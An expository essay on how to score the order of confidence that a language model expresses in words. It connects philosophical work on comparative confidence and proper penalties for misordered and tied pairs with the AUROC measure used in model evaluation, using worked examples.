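# Scoring language models' confidence rankings when they give no probabilities

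## What it means to be more confident in one claim than another

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, usually in reply to a prompt. A "claim" here is any statement or answer by the model that a person can mark true or false. Some claims are false, so people who rely on the model need to know which ones to check first. Often the model expresses its confidence only in words. It may call one answer "almost certain" and another "a guess", or, when a user asks, say which of two answers it is more confident in. Researchers can compare this ordering with the facts even though it contains no probabilities. The more consistently true claims rank above false ones, the better the ordering. Scoring a confidence ranking means measuring that consistency with a number. Philosophers of belief and engineers who test language models have both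 worked on this problem, mostly without citing each other.

Philosophers call the attitude of being more confident in one claim than in another, or equally confident in both, comparative confidence. Elliott's *Comparativism and the Measurement of Belief* gives the example of Sally, who is more confident that she will find good coffee in Melbourne than in Sydney, and exactly as confident of finding it in Sydney as of winning next week's lottery. Sally can have both attitudes without any view on whether her chance of finding good coffee in Melbourne is 60% or 90%.

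All-or-nothing belief concerns one claim at a time, whereas being more confident in one claim than another involves a comparison. A traveller may believe both that Paris is in France and that the train leaves at nine, and would still bet far more on the first. A numerical probability also applies to one claim at a time, but two probabilities can be compared. Someone who is 80% confident in one claim and 60% confident in another is more confident in the first, though that ranking alone is not enough to work out the percentages.

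*Comparative Learning* (Eva, 2023) expresses the basic comparative judgement as "I am at least as confident in *p* as I am in *q*". Someone is more confident in *p* than in *q* if this judgement holds but its reverse does not, and equally confident in both if both hold. A set of numbers agrees with a person's ranking if one claim's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the person is at least as confident in the first claim as in the second. Many sets agree with the same ranking. For three claims ordered from most to least confident, the numbers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 agree with the ranking, and so do 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

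Comparisons of confidence can sometimes show how much more confident someone is in one claim than another, not just which claim ranks higher. Suppose Sally is about to roll a die and is equally confident of each of the six faces. "Two or more" combines five outcomes, and she is as confident of each as she is of rolling a one. Some philosophers, called comparativists, would use this to explain what it means for her to be five times as confident of rolling two or more as of rolling a one. They hold that degrees of belief consist entirely of such comparisons. Elliott doubts that comparativism succeeds, but this matters little for scoring, because a test set of unrelated claims contains no such combinations and comparisons among them give only an order.

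Philosophers long neglected the question of which rankings a rational person may have, as Eva remarks, and they still disagree on the answer. In one approach, Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy fault a ranking if some other ranking would be more accurate however the facts turned out. The abstract for Fitelson's 2014 talk at the London School of Economics, *Towards an Epistemic Foundation for Comparative Confidence*, describes the method as extending James Joyce's argument about numerical judgements to comparative ones. Any such argument needs a penalty for each pair of claims ranked in the wrong order, and the same penalty can be used to score language models' rankings.

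### Forms of report

A model can report its confidence without numbers in several ways, and they do not all produce the same kind of ranking.

When a model reports its confidence by picking a label from a fixed list, the evaluator chooses the labels. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave each model a question, the answer options and its own earlier answer, and asked it to put its confidence into one of ten classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They defined each class as a tenth of the probability scale, but only the order of the classes matters for a ranking. Answers in the same class tie, so with ten classes for 1,000 questions, there must be many ties.

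A hedge in free text is also a worded report, but the model picks the words. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, survey hedges ranging from single words such as "must", "might" and "probably" to compounds such as "a slight yet plausible chance". An evaluator has to rank these phrases by confidence before scoring them. Even among humans, a hedge is an imperfect sign of doubt, because people also hedge to be polite or avoid blame. Hedges can also be rare. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT wrongly identified or cited news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Giving all the unhedged responses the same rank would have tied 92.5% of the responses, leaving the evaluator little to order.

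In a direct comparison, an evaluator asks a model which of two claims it is more confident in. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed a model two questions with its answers to both and asked which one it was more confident of having answered correctly. Their prompt required the model to name one question, which ruled out ties. The model's choices could still form a circle, with the first answer favoured over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. No ranking agrees with all three of those choices. Shrivastava and colleagues found occasional circles. An evaluator can score each comparison separately, or merge them all into one ranking and score that.

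The last form is a sorted list, in which the model receives all the claims and puts them in order. The ranking cannot be circular, and it cannot contain ties unless the prompt allows them. However, the model must separate claims that it might not otherwise have distinguished.

### Why an evaluator may want only the order

One problem with asking models for percentages is that they often repeat a few values, so their answers are less precise than they look. In tests that Shrivastava and colleagues cite, GPT-4 gave 0.9 for half of all examples. People also round, saying 50 when they mean 47, and Ulmer and colleagues point out that listeners treat multiples of five as approximations.

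The other problem arises when a model expresses its confidence in words. To check "likely" against the facts as a probability, an evaluator must first decide what percentage it stands for, and people disagree about what such words mean. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, speakers and listeners used "possible" for probabilities anywhere between 17% and 89%, with an average of 42%. Interpretations also varied with the stakes, as participants took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it concerned deafness than when it concerned insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Scoring the order avoids the conversion because evaluators only have to agree that "almost certain" ranks above "possible", not by how much.

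A third reason for scoring the order is now somewhat weaker. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) found that the models of that time could not give coherent probabilities, which made asking for them seem unwise. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports that the probabilities models state are relatively good measurements of whatever drives their other answers, especially in highly capable models. An evaluator who works with a strong current model and can choose the prompt may therefore do well to ask for probabilities. The case for scoring the order is clearest when evaluators have only the model's words and cannot ask for numbers.

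### Order and calibration

Users care about how often claims at a given level of confidence turn out true, and a ranking leaves this out. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and that frequency. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true.

A model can rank claims well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose that two of four claims are true. A model that gives all four 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are true, but its numbers do not help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. (Shrivastava and colleagues use an example of this kind to explain why they do not rely on calibration error.) A second model that gives the true claims 99% and the false ones 98% ranks them perfectly but is very badly calibrated, since none of the claims at 98% is true.

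An evaluator can therefore repair calibration without changing the order, by replacing each number with another that keeps its place in the ranking. The second model would be perfectly calibrated if every 99 became 100 and every 98 became 0. In practice the repair is less drastic. Kumaran and colleagues divided each model's raw scores for the answer options by a constant, chosen to make confidence match accuracy more closely, and they state that this preserves the rank order. It always does for questions with two options, but with four, the number they used, the order can occasionally change. Suppose the top answer to one question has probability 0.70, with 0.10 on each of the other three, and the top answer to another has 0.60, with nearly all the rest on one other option. Dividing the raw scores by two turns 0.70 into about 0.47 and 0.60 into about 0.55, which reverses their order.

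No repair of this kind helps a model that puts false claims above true ones. The order has to be right to begin with.

### Pairs of claims

Checking an order against the truth comes down to checking pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, the facts do not favour either, and the same goes for two false claims. The informative case is a mixed pair, in which one claim is true and the other false. Three things can happen to it:

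- the true claim ranks above the false one, and the pair is correctly ordered;
- the false claim ranks above the true one, and the pair is misordered;
- both claims have the same rank, and the pair is tied.

The best possible ranking puts every true claim above every false one, so that all its mixed pairs are correctly ordered.

To see how the different measures work, suppose Model A makes ten claims, six true and four false. It labels each claim "certain", "likely" or "unsure", in decreasing order of confidence.

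| Label | Claims | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| likely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| unsure | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Ten claims, six true and four false, make 45 pairs. Of these, 15 contain two true claims, 6 contain two false claims, and 24 (6 × 4) are mixed. The next table sorts them by the labels of the two claims.

| | 1 false claim, "certain" | 1 false claim, "likely" | 2 false claims, "unsure" |
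|---|---|---|---|
| **3 true claims, "certain"** | 3 tied | 3 correctly ordered | 6 correctly ordered |
| **2 true claims, "likely"** | 2 misordered | 2 tied | 4 correctly ordered |
| **1 true claim, "unsure"** | 1 misordered | 1 misordered | 2 tied |

Model A therefore has 13 correctly ordered pairs, 4 misordered pairs and 7 tied pairs. Suppose that in one misordered pair, the false claim labeled "certain" is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the true claim labeled "unsure" is that Nauru has no official capital. A user who trusted the labels would check the claim about Nauru and repeat the one about Sydney. The Sydney claim is in three of the four misordered pairs because it is ranked above all three true claims outside the "certain" group.

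Model A's claims are true more often when their labels express more confidence. Three quarters of the "certain" claims are true, two thirds of the "likely" ones and one third of the "unsure" ones. Whether Model A is well calibrated can't be determined until someone assigns a percentage to each label, but the ranking within each of the 24 pairs is the same for any percentages that keep the labels in order. Penalizing each misordered or tied pair turns the counts into a score. One common way of adding up the penalties gives AUROC, a standard measure in the testing of language models.

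### What the score is about

All of this concerns the words that the model produced. Whether they match anything inside it is a separate question, and a disputed one.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) conclude that researchers who ascribe credences, the philosophers' term for degrees of confidence, to a language model generally mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. A small separate network can learn to use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true, but this could also happen if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

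Keeling and Street also worry that the usual methods may not detect a model's credences, even if it has them. A model generates its reply by a random draw, so it might have stated a different level of confidence. Asking the same question many times shows the spread of answers, but that spread depends on settings the user controls, such as the "temperature", which adjusts how random the draw is. Keeling and Street think suitable settings could remove this distortion, but they see no established reason why the spread should reflect credences even then. The model's output probabilities do not obviously help either. They belong to words or pieces of words, so "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" each have their own, and they change when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

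Whether language models have beliefs is still disputed. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe positions ranging from the view that talk of a model's beliefs is a category mistake, to the view that it is a useful fiction, to the view that it is literally warranted because it best explains what models do. Smolin and Wilder provide new evidence for taking such talk seriously. They collected 16 kinds of output from each model, including probabilities, decisions and bets, on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. They then inferred a single hidden number per case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. The predictions put the outputs in the right order 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones.

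That is a strong result about prediction, but Keeling and Street had asked for a real mental state that causes the behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder expressly leave aside what belief is. Kumaran and colleagues come closer to showing such a cause. When they strengthened an internal confidence signal in one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, it declined fewer questions, and when they weakened the signal, it declined more. They also found that worded confidence conveys only part of the model's internal information about confidence, so a poor ranking in words does not necessarily mean that the model lacked the information for a better one.

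An evaluator can score the ranking without deciding whether it reflects underlying credences, because the score requires only the order in the report and the truth of each claim. Keeling and Street grant a similar point about calibration, that someone who just wants calibrated estimates need not care whether they reflect underlying credences. A model that merely imitates a careful speaker still deserves its score if it puts true claims above false ones, although the score is no evidence that the model is being honest about itself. Their argument about random draws does matter in practice, because the same model may label the same claim "likely" on one run and "unsure" on the next. The score therefore applies to the model together with the prompt and settings that produced the labels.

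## The penalty for a single misordered pair

Model A's 24 mixed pairs included 4 misordered and 7 tied ones. To turn those counts into a score, an evaluator has to decide how much more heavily to penalize a misordered pair than a tied one. Ranking the claim about Sydney above the one about Nauru is clearly worse than giving both the same label, but it is not obvious whether it is twice as bad or ten times as bad.

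A measure for rankings has to apply to the comparisons themselves. If an evaluator instead replaces the ranking with numbers and uses a measure meant for probabilities, the result depends heavily on which numbers the evaluator picks. The best-known such measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between each number and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). If a person ranks three claims and only the top two are true, the squared gaps add up to 0.21 for the numbers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 but to 0.73 for 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although both sets fit her ranking. *Comparative Probabilities* (Konek, 2019) discusses a view on which such numbers are only a convenient record of a person's comparisons, so their distance from the truth is not a fault in her opinions.

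Fitelson and McCarthy proposed a measure of this kind in the joint work behind Fitelson's 2014 talk. They circulated it as a handout, and Konek still cites it as a manuscript. Two critics, Raidl and Spohn, published a full account of the measure in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory* (2020).

### Finding the two unknown penalties

Suppose someone compares two claims. If she ranks a true claim above a false one, she has made no mistake, and the penalty is 0. The penalty is also 0 if she is equally confident in two true claims or two false ones. Being equally confident in a true claim and a false one seems to be at least a small mistake. Fitelson and McCarthy set the penalty for it at 1, which fixes the unit.

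Two penalties are still undecided, *y* for a misordered pair and *x* for ranking one claim above another when both are true or both are false. It is not obvious that *x* should be 0, since one might think a perfect ranking would give all the true claims the same rank.

| Report | Only A is true | Only B is true | Both true or both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0 | *y* | *x* |
| A and B tied | 1 | 1 | 0 |
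| B above A | *y* | 0 | *x* |

Fitelson and McCarthy settle both values with one requirement, which they call evidential propriety. Suppose the person assigns a probability to each claim and uses these to calculate the average penalty she should expect from each of the three possible reports. If she thinks A is more probable than B, no report should have a lower expected penalty than ranking A above B. If she thinks they are equally probable, no report should have a lower expected penalty than a tie. Without this requirement, she could lower her expected penalty by misreporting her opinion.

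The only values that meet the requirement are *x* = 0 and *y* = 2. Raidl and Spohn give this result without its proof, but a little algebra is enough. Let *a* be the probability that only A is true, and *b* the probability that only B is true. The probability that both claims have the same truth value is then 1 − *a* − *b*. The case in which both are true adds equally to the probability of A and to that of B, so A is more probable than B exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. The expected penalties are:

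- for ranking A above B, *yb* + *x*(1 − *a* − *b*);
- for a tie, *a* + *b*;
- for ranking B above A, *ya* + *x*(1 − *a* − *b*).

If A and B are certain to have the same truth value, *a* and *b* are both 0 and the claims are equally probable. A tie then gets no penalty and a strict ranking gets a penalty of *x*, so *x* cannot be negative. If A is instead very slightly more probable than B, but the two are still almost certain to have the same truth value, the penalty for a tie is close to 0 and the penalty for ranking A above B is close to *x*. Any positive *x* would therefore make the tie score better in some case where A is more probable, so *x* must be 0.

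Suppose that the claims are equally probable, so that *a* = *b*. The penalty is 2*a* for a tie and *ya* for either strict ranking, so *y* must be at least 2 to keep a strict ranking from beating the tie. If A is more probable, the penalty for ranking it first is *yb*, which must not exceed the tie's penalty of *a* + *b*. When *a* is only slightly greater than *b*, *a* + *b* is only slightly greater than 2*b*, so *y* cannot be more than 2.

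The argument works only if the requirement holds for every assignment of probabilities. Raidl and Spohn's wording requires it to hold only for some assignment, which would be too weak, because *x* = 1 and *y* = 3 would also pass for the toss of a fair coin alone.

The expected penalty is 2*b* for ranking A above B, *a* + *b* for a tie and 2*a* for ranking B above A. If A and B are independent claims with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, then *a*, the probability that only A is true, is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and *b*, the probability that only B is true, is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The expected penalty is therefore 0.24 for ranking A above B, 0.44 for a tie and 0.64 for ranking B above A, so a person who believes these probabilities does best by reporting the ranking she believes.

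With other values, she can lower her expected penalty by reporting a ranking she doesn't believe. If *x* were 1, the expected penalty for ranking A above B would rise by 0.56, the probability that the claims have the same truth value, to 0.80. The expected penalty for a tie would stay at 0.44, so she should report a tie even though she thinks A is more probable. A larger *y* also encourages ties, but only between claims with fairly close probabilities. At *y* = 3, ranking A first has a lower expected penalty than a tie only if A's odds, *a*, are more than twice B's odds, *b*. This is true for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 but not for 0.8 and 0.7, where the expected penalty is 0.42 for ranking A first and 0.38 for a tie.

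A smaller *y* instead encourages people to invent a difference between claims they consider equally likely. At *y* = 1.5, someone who gives two independent claims a probability of 0.6 each would expect a penalty of 0.48 for tying them and 0.36 for putting either one first.

### Ties are never strictly the best report

Under the Fitelson–McCarthy penalty, a tie has an expected penalty of *a* + *b*, halfway between those of the two strict rankings, 2*b* and 2*a*. If one claim is more probable, ranking it first gives a lower expected penalty than a tie. If the claims are equally probable, all three reports have the same expected penalty. A tie is therefore never better than both strict rankings.

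Measures for numerical probabilities usually meet a stricter standard. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a person expects a better score from reporting her own probability than from reporting any other number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, these are the rules philosophers now most commonly assume. No choice of *x* and *y* can achieve the same for ties. The expected penalties change smoothly with the probabilities, so if a tie were strictly best for two equally probable claims, it would still be best when one claim became very slightly more probable, even though the correct report would then rank that claim higher.

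A prompt that forbids ties therefore does not put a model at an expected disadvantage. A model that cannot tell which of two claims is more likely to be true can rank either one higher and, given its own confidence, should expect the same penalty as for a tie. Its actual penalty will vary more, because on a mixed pair the penalty is always 1 for a tie but either 0 or 2 for an arbitrary choice. Since the expected penalties are equal, a good score is no evidence that a model's ties or fine distinctions reflect its actual confidence.

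### Rankings that are worse however the facts turn out

Fitelson and McCarthy wanted the measure for a different purpose, to find out what rankings a rational person may have. For each possible world, meaning each complete way the facts could be, they add up a ranking's penalties over all pairs of claims. No ranking has the lowest total in every possible world, since a ranking that fits one world perfectly makes mistakes in others. One ranking dominates another if its total is at least as low in every possible world and lower in at least one. Their rule is that a rational person's ranking should not be dominated.

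In the simplest case, a coin toss, Raidl and Spohn compare two rankings of four claims: the coin lands heads, it lands tails, a claim that must be true ("heads or tails") and a claim that cannot be true ("heads and tails"). The first ranking puts the necessary claim at the top, heads and tails level in the middle, and the impossible claim at the bottom. Its only mistake is the tie between heads and tails, so its total is 1 whichever way the coin lands. The second ranking drops heads and tails to the bottom, level with the impossible claim. Whichever way the coin lands, the true one then ties with two false claims, so the total is 2 and the second ranking is dominated by the first.

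A third ranking might put heads above tails and otherwise copy the first. Its total is 0 if the coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, so neither it nor the first ranking dominates the other. Dominance cannot establish which way a coin is likely to land, or even that a fair coin deserves equal confidence in both results.

Fitelson and McCarthy proved one condition that every undominated ranking meets and another that guarantees a ranking is undominated, but they did not find a single condition that does both. In both proofs they assume that the person has compared every pair of claims, an assumption that Raidl and Spohn adopt but do not defend.

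The necessary condition applies when B entails A, meaning that A must be true if B is, and a person is more confident in A than in B. For any claim C that cannot be true together with A, she must then also be more confident in "A or C" than in "B or C". For example, anyone who is more confident that a die will land on five or six than that it will land on six must be more confident in "one, five or six" than in "one or six".

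A ranking meets this condition and some basic ones exactly when it agrees with a Dempster–Shafer belief function. Such a function spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities, and the degree of belief in a claim is the combined weight of all the sets that guarantee it. Someone who has learned only that a die landed on an even number can put weight on the set {2, 4, 6} without dividing it among the three numbers. Their degrees of belief in a claim and its negation can therefore add up to less than 1, while probabilities must add up to exactly 1.

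No ranking can dominate a given ranking if the given ranking agrees with some probability function that gives every possible world a probability above 0. Because the penalty is proper, no other ranking has a lower expected total penalty under that function. A dominating ranking would have a total penalty that is no higher in any world and lower in at least one. Since every world has some probability, its expected total would be lower, which contradicts propriety.

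There is a large gap between the two conditions. An intermediate one, additivity, requires that the order of two claims stay the same when a third, incompatible with both, is added to each as an alternative. Raidl and Spohn report that additivity neither guarantees that a ranking is undominated nor follows from its being undominated. It is also too weak to guarantee agreement with a probability function, as Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 with an example that Konek explains. In terms of a race between five horses, suppose someone is more confident

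- that horse 4 will win than that 1 or 3 will;
- that 2 or 3 will win than that 1 or 4 will;
- that 1 or 5 will win than that 3 or 4 will.

If her ranking agreed with probabilities, adding the three comparisons would show that a win by horse 2 or 5 is more probable than a win by horse 1, 3 or 4. But she can rank those two claims the other way round without violating additivity.

According to Eva, the requirements that Fitelson and McCarthy justified are therefore significantly weaker than agreement with probabilities. For the stronger requirement, he cites a 2016 argument by Thomas Icard that appeals to practical losses rather than accuracy. It resembles the "money pump", in which a person accepts a series of trades that together leave her worse off.

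Dominance rules out no rankings in the typical test of a language model. If the claims in a test set are logically unrelated, an evaluator can take any ranking of them, assign probabilities between 0 and 1 in the same order, and treat the claims as independent. The resulting probability function meets the sufficient condition, so the ranking is undominated even if it puts every false claim above every true one, and the evaluator needs an answer key to measure how bad it is.

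### Claims that entail other claims

When one claim entails another, however, ranking the stronger claim higher can never be right. "Einstein won two Nobel Prizes" entails "Einstein won a Nobel Prize", since the first cannot be true without the second. If a model is more confident in the first, it incurs no penalty when the claims are both true or both false. When they differ, as they do here because Einstein won only one, the second must be the true one, so the pair is misordered. Ranking the second claim higher is never penalized.

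Correcting the mistake also improves the ranking as a whole. Suppose the evaluator swaps the two claims and leaves everything else in place. If both claims are true or both are false, the total penalty stays the same. If only the weaker claim is true, the swap moves a true claim up and a false one down, so the total penalty falls. The corrected ranking therefore dominates the original.

An evaluator can use this to check a model without an answer key. The test set must include some pairs in which one claim entails the other. Each time the model ranks the stronger claim higher, it has made a definite reasoning error, whether or not either claim is true. The check should count only strict reversals. A tie is also a mistake if only the weaker claim is true, but a model limited to three or four labels will often have to give both claims the same label.

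People make this error too. In the "conjunction fallacy", they judge two claims more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Vincenzo Crupi, Katya Tentori and Fitelson suggested in a 2016 talk that these judgements usually reflect a sound assessment of how strongly the evidence supports each claim. Evidence can raise the probability of a detailed story more than that of a simple claim, even though the story remains less probable. A language model that fails the check may likewise be ranking claims by how well they fit the prompt.

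However, the ban on dominated rankings does not rule out every odd pattern. If someone is more confident in A than in B, it seems she should not also be more confident that A is false than that B is false. A ranking that agrees with probabilities cannot have this pattern, but an undominated ranking can, which surprised Raidl and Spohn. To test for it, an evaluator has to ask about the negations separately.

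### Whether propriety assumes too much

Raidl and Spohn object that Fitelson and McCarthy's argument favours probability from the start. A penalty is proper if it suits someone who has probabilities and ranks claims by them. Rankings that agree with probabilities are almost bound to do well under a penalty chosen this way, so their doing well is weak evidence that rational rankings should agree with probabilities.

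The same complaint has a longer history for numerical confidence. Norton's *Scoring rules* argues that strictly proper scoring rules are contrived to favour probabilities, so a proof based on them can covertly assume its conclusion. Norton also points out that such a proof works when the measure squares the gap between a number and the truth, but fails if the exponent is 2.01 or 1.99. Small changes to the penalty for a misordered pair matter just as much. At *y* = 2.01, a tie would have the lowest expected penalty whenever *a* was greater than *b* by less than 1%. It is less clear whether the results on dominance would still hold after such a change, and Raidl and Spohn say they do not know how much depends on the exact value.

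McCarthy told Raidl and Spohn that he and Fitelson had a defence of propriety from more basic axioms, which would answer part of the objection. Raidl and Spohn still see a bias towards probability. They add that the defence assumes extensionality, roughly that accuracy depends only on the judgements and the truth values of the claims. This rules out their suggestion that a mistake about two claims might count for less if it follows from other mistakes about logically related ones.

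The objection is strong against using the measure to show that rational people must have rankings that agree with probabilities. It matters much less for scoring a language model, because the evaluator is not trying to prove that confidence should follow the laws of probability. The evaluator wants a score whose expected value a model cannot improve by ranking claims contrary to its own estimates of how likely they are, which is what propriety requires. Propriety is useful even if the model has no probabilities in any deeper sense, because developers may train models to get better scores, and an improper penalty would push the models towards too many ties or too few.

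### Whether a tie is a mistake

Raidl and Spohn also deny that a tie is ever a mistake. They argue that if it is wrong not to distinguish between a true claim and a false one, then in the same spirit it should be wrong to distinguish between two true claims, which they think is much too strong. Fitelson and McCarthy have a reason for treating the two cases differently, since a positive *x* would punish people for reporting differences in probability that they really see. But this reason relies on propriety, so it will not persuade someone who has already rejected propriety.

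If ties carry no penalty, something else must discourage what Raidl and Spohn call the flight into indifference. Someone who is equally confident in every claim that could be either true or false never ranks a false claim above a true one. Raidl and Spohn propose rewarding success. They quote William James's advice to believe truth and shun error, and complain that Fitelson and McCarthy's measure covers only shunning error.

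Rewarding correctly ordered pairs changes very little by itself. Suppose a correctly ordered pair earns 1 point, a tied pair 0 and a misordered pair −1. Each score is 1 minus the Fitelson–McCarthy penalty, so giving a tie 0 points under this method is equivalent to counting it as half a mistake under theirs. The number of mixed pairs depends only on the facts, so in any given world the two methods agree on which of two rankings is better.

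The main difference between the two sides is that Raidl and Spohn refuse to trade correct orderings against wrong ones. They put avoiding misordered pairs first and count correct pairs only when the numbers of misordered pairs are equal. Applied to an answer key, this priority would have an absurd result. A model that gives all ten claims the same label helps no one, but it misorders no pairs, so it would beat Model A, which orders 13 pairs correctly and misorders 4. It would even beat a model that orders 23 pairs correctly and misorders 1. Under the Fitelson–McCarthy penalty, the model with 23 correct pairs has a total of 2, and the one with uniform labels has a total of 24.

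Raidl and Spohn apply their priority differently. They consider all possible worlds and compare two rankings only if both put the worlds themselves in the same order of credibility. Among such rankings, they first minimize the number of misordered pairs in as many worlds as possible. They then maximize the number of correctly ordered pairs in those worlds, and repeat both steps for the remaining worlds. A further adjustment counts certain comparisons as flawed even when they are right, to discourage sets of comparisons that could never all be right together. The rankings that satisfy the finished rule are exactly those that agree with Spohn's own theory of belief, which uses whole numbers to measure how firmly a person believes or disbelieves a claim.

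Suppose that one of three lottery tickets will win, and a person thinks each is equally likely to do so. Each ticket has two claims, that it will win and that it will lose, so there are six claims, three true and three false. Ranking them by probability puts the three "lose" claims, at two thirds each, above the three "win" claims, at one third each. This ranking is certain to contain a mistake, because whichever ticket wins, its false "lose" claim ranks above its true "win" claim.

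| Ranking of the six claims | Correctly ordered | Misordered | Tied | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| All level | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The counts are the same whichever ticket wins, so the ranking by probability dominates the level one on Fitelson and McCarthy's measure. Under Raidl and Spohn's rule, the level ranking is better because it avoids the one misordered pair. Their rule gives this result whenever a person finds all the possible worlds equally credible. It avoids the result in other cases only because it does not compare her ranking with one that treats the worlds as equals.

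The underlying disagreement is about whether a rational person can accept a ranking that is certain to contain an error. Raidl and Spohn think accuracy loses its point if a ranking has no chance of being free of misordered pairs. Fitelson and McCarthy's work starts from puzzles like the lottery, which suggest that sensible opinions sometimes make such errors unavoidable. For anyone deciding what to rely on, the ranking by probability is surely more useful, since each ticket is more likely to lose than to win.

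An evaluator could not use Raidl and Spohn's rule in any case, because an answer key describes only the actual world, and a model's labels for ten claims do not show how credible it finds every possible combination of truths and falsehoods. Raidl and Spohn argue that each theory of rational belief can be matched with a plausible measure of accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot decide between the theories. They do not claim that their own measure is superior. They admit that they designed the rule to reach their result, but reply that propriety was no more neutral.

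### Judging confidence by guesses

One can judge a ranking against the facts without giving mistakes a numerical penalty. Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, a book due from Princeton University Press, asks how a degree of confidence can be right or wrong at all. *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, by Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, explains her answer, which is that a person's confidence is accurate to the extent that the guesses it permits are true. If someone is more confident in A than in B and has to guess one of them, she may guess A but not B. If she is equally confident in both, she may guess either.

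Questions can also come with a supposition. Builes and colleagues give the example of guessing whether, if it rains tomorrow, Ali will bring an umbrella or Ben will wear rain boots. The guess is accurate or inaccurate only if it does rain.

Builes and colleagues do not discuss applying the supposition to pairs of claims, but their definitions lead to the same focus on mixed pairs. If someone supposes that exactly one of A and B is true and guesses which, her guess counts only if the pair is mixed. The guess is then true if she ranked the pair correctly and false if she misordered it. If she ranked the claims equally, she could guess either one, so her guess could be true or false. With the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, she should guess A, and she can expect to be right in 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%, of the cases that count.

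The guessing account does not use the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Builes and colleagues consider this an advantage because some philosophers reject the assumptions behind the usual scoring rules, and Horowitz can argue without those assumptions that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. They also think it is an advantage that the account never adds up the accuracy of different opinions. In a theory that does, a bad opinion on one subject can seem justified if holding it leads to enough good opinions on others. Many philosophers consider this the wrong kind of reason for holding an opinion.

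This restraint is less attractive to someone who has to choose between two language models. If one model correctly orders every mixed pair that the other does, and some more, the guesses alone show that its ranking is better. But usually each model correctly orders some pairs that the other gets wrong. The guessing account then doesn't establish which ranking is better overall, and the evaluator has to decide how many correct orderings make up for an incorrect one.

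## Scoring a whole ranking

The simplest way to score a whole ranking is to add up the penalties. Under the Fitelson–McCarthy penalty, Model A's 4 misordered pairs add 2 each and its 7 tied pairs add 1 each, for a total of 15. The worst possible total for its ten claims is 48, since a ranking could misorder all 24 mixed pairs. With this sum, one correct ordering makes up for one wrong one, because the two pairs together have a total penalty of 2, the same as two ties. The guessing account leaves this ratio open.

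### From the total penalty to AUROC

Engineers who test language models commonly report AUROC instead, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows the shares of true and false claims that someone accepts as they add one label at a time, starting with the most confident. Accepting only Model A's "certain" claims means accepting 3 of the 6 true claims (50%) and 1 of the 4 false ones (25%). Adding the "likely" claims raises these shares to 83% and 50%, and accepting everything raises both to 100%. An evaluator plots the share of true claims against the share of false ones and joins the points with straight lines, starting where both shares are zero. The area under Model A's curve is 0.6875 out of a possible 1.

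This area can also be found by counting pairs. The plot can be divided into six rows, one for each true claim, and four columns, one for each false claim, with the most confident claims at the bottom and on the left. Each of the 24 cells then stands for one mixed pair. The cells for the 13 correctly ordered pairs lie under the curve, and those for the 4 misordered pairs lie above it. True and false claims with the same label form a block of tied cells. The curve crosses each block from corner to corner, so half of the block lies under it. The area is therefore 13 cells plus half of the 7 tied cells, or 16.5 out of 24. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim ranks above a randomly chosen false one, with ties decided by a coin toss.

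The total penalty and AUROC turn out to be the same measure on different scales. What follows is a derivation made here from the two definitions, not a published result. Suppose a list contains *m* true claims and *k* false ones, and therefore *mk* mixed pairs. Let *C* be the number of correctly ordered pairs, *W* the number of misordered (wrong) pairs and *T* the number of tied pairs. Then:

- *C* + *W* + *T* = *mk*, because every mixed pair is of one of these kinds;
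- total penalty = 2*W* + *T*;
- AUROC = (*C* + *T*/2) / *mk*.

Subtracting AUROC from 1 gives (*W* + *T*/2) / *mk*. Multiplying this by 2*mk* gives 2*W* + *T*, which is the total penalty. Therefore:

total penalty = 2*mk*(1 − AUROC)

For Model A, this is 2 × 24 × 0.3125 = 15, as before. The answer key fixes *m* and *k*, so if two models rank the same marked claims, the one with the lower total penalty always has the higher AUROC. The identity depends on the penalty for a misordered pair being exactly twice the penalty for a tie, which is the ratio that propriety requires. AUROC has the same ratio, since it gives a tie half the credit of a correct ordering.

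### Where the two can come apart

Two models that answer the same questions usually have different numbers of true and false claims, so their total penalties are not comparable. A model with nine true answers and one false one has only 9 mixed pairs. If it gives all ten answers the same label, its total penalty is 9, which is lower than Model A's 15, even though its labels are useless and its AUROC is 0.5, the value for random guessing. To compare models with different answers, an evaluator should divide each total by its maximum, 2*mk*, which amounts to using AUROC.

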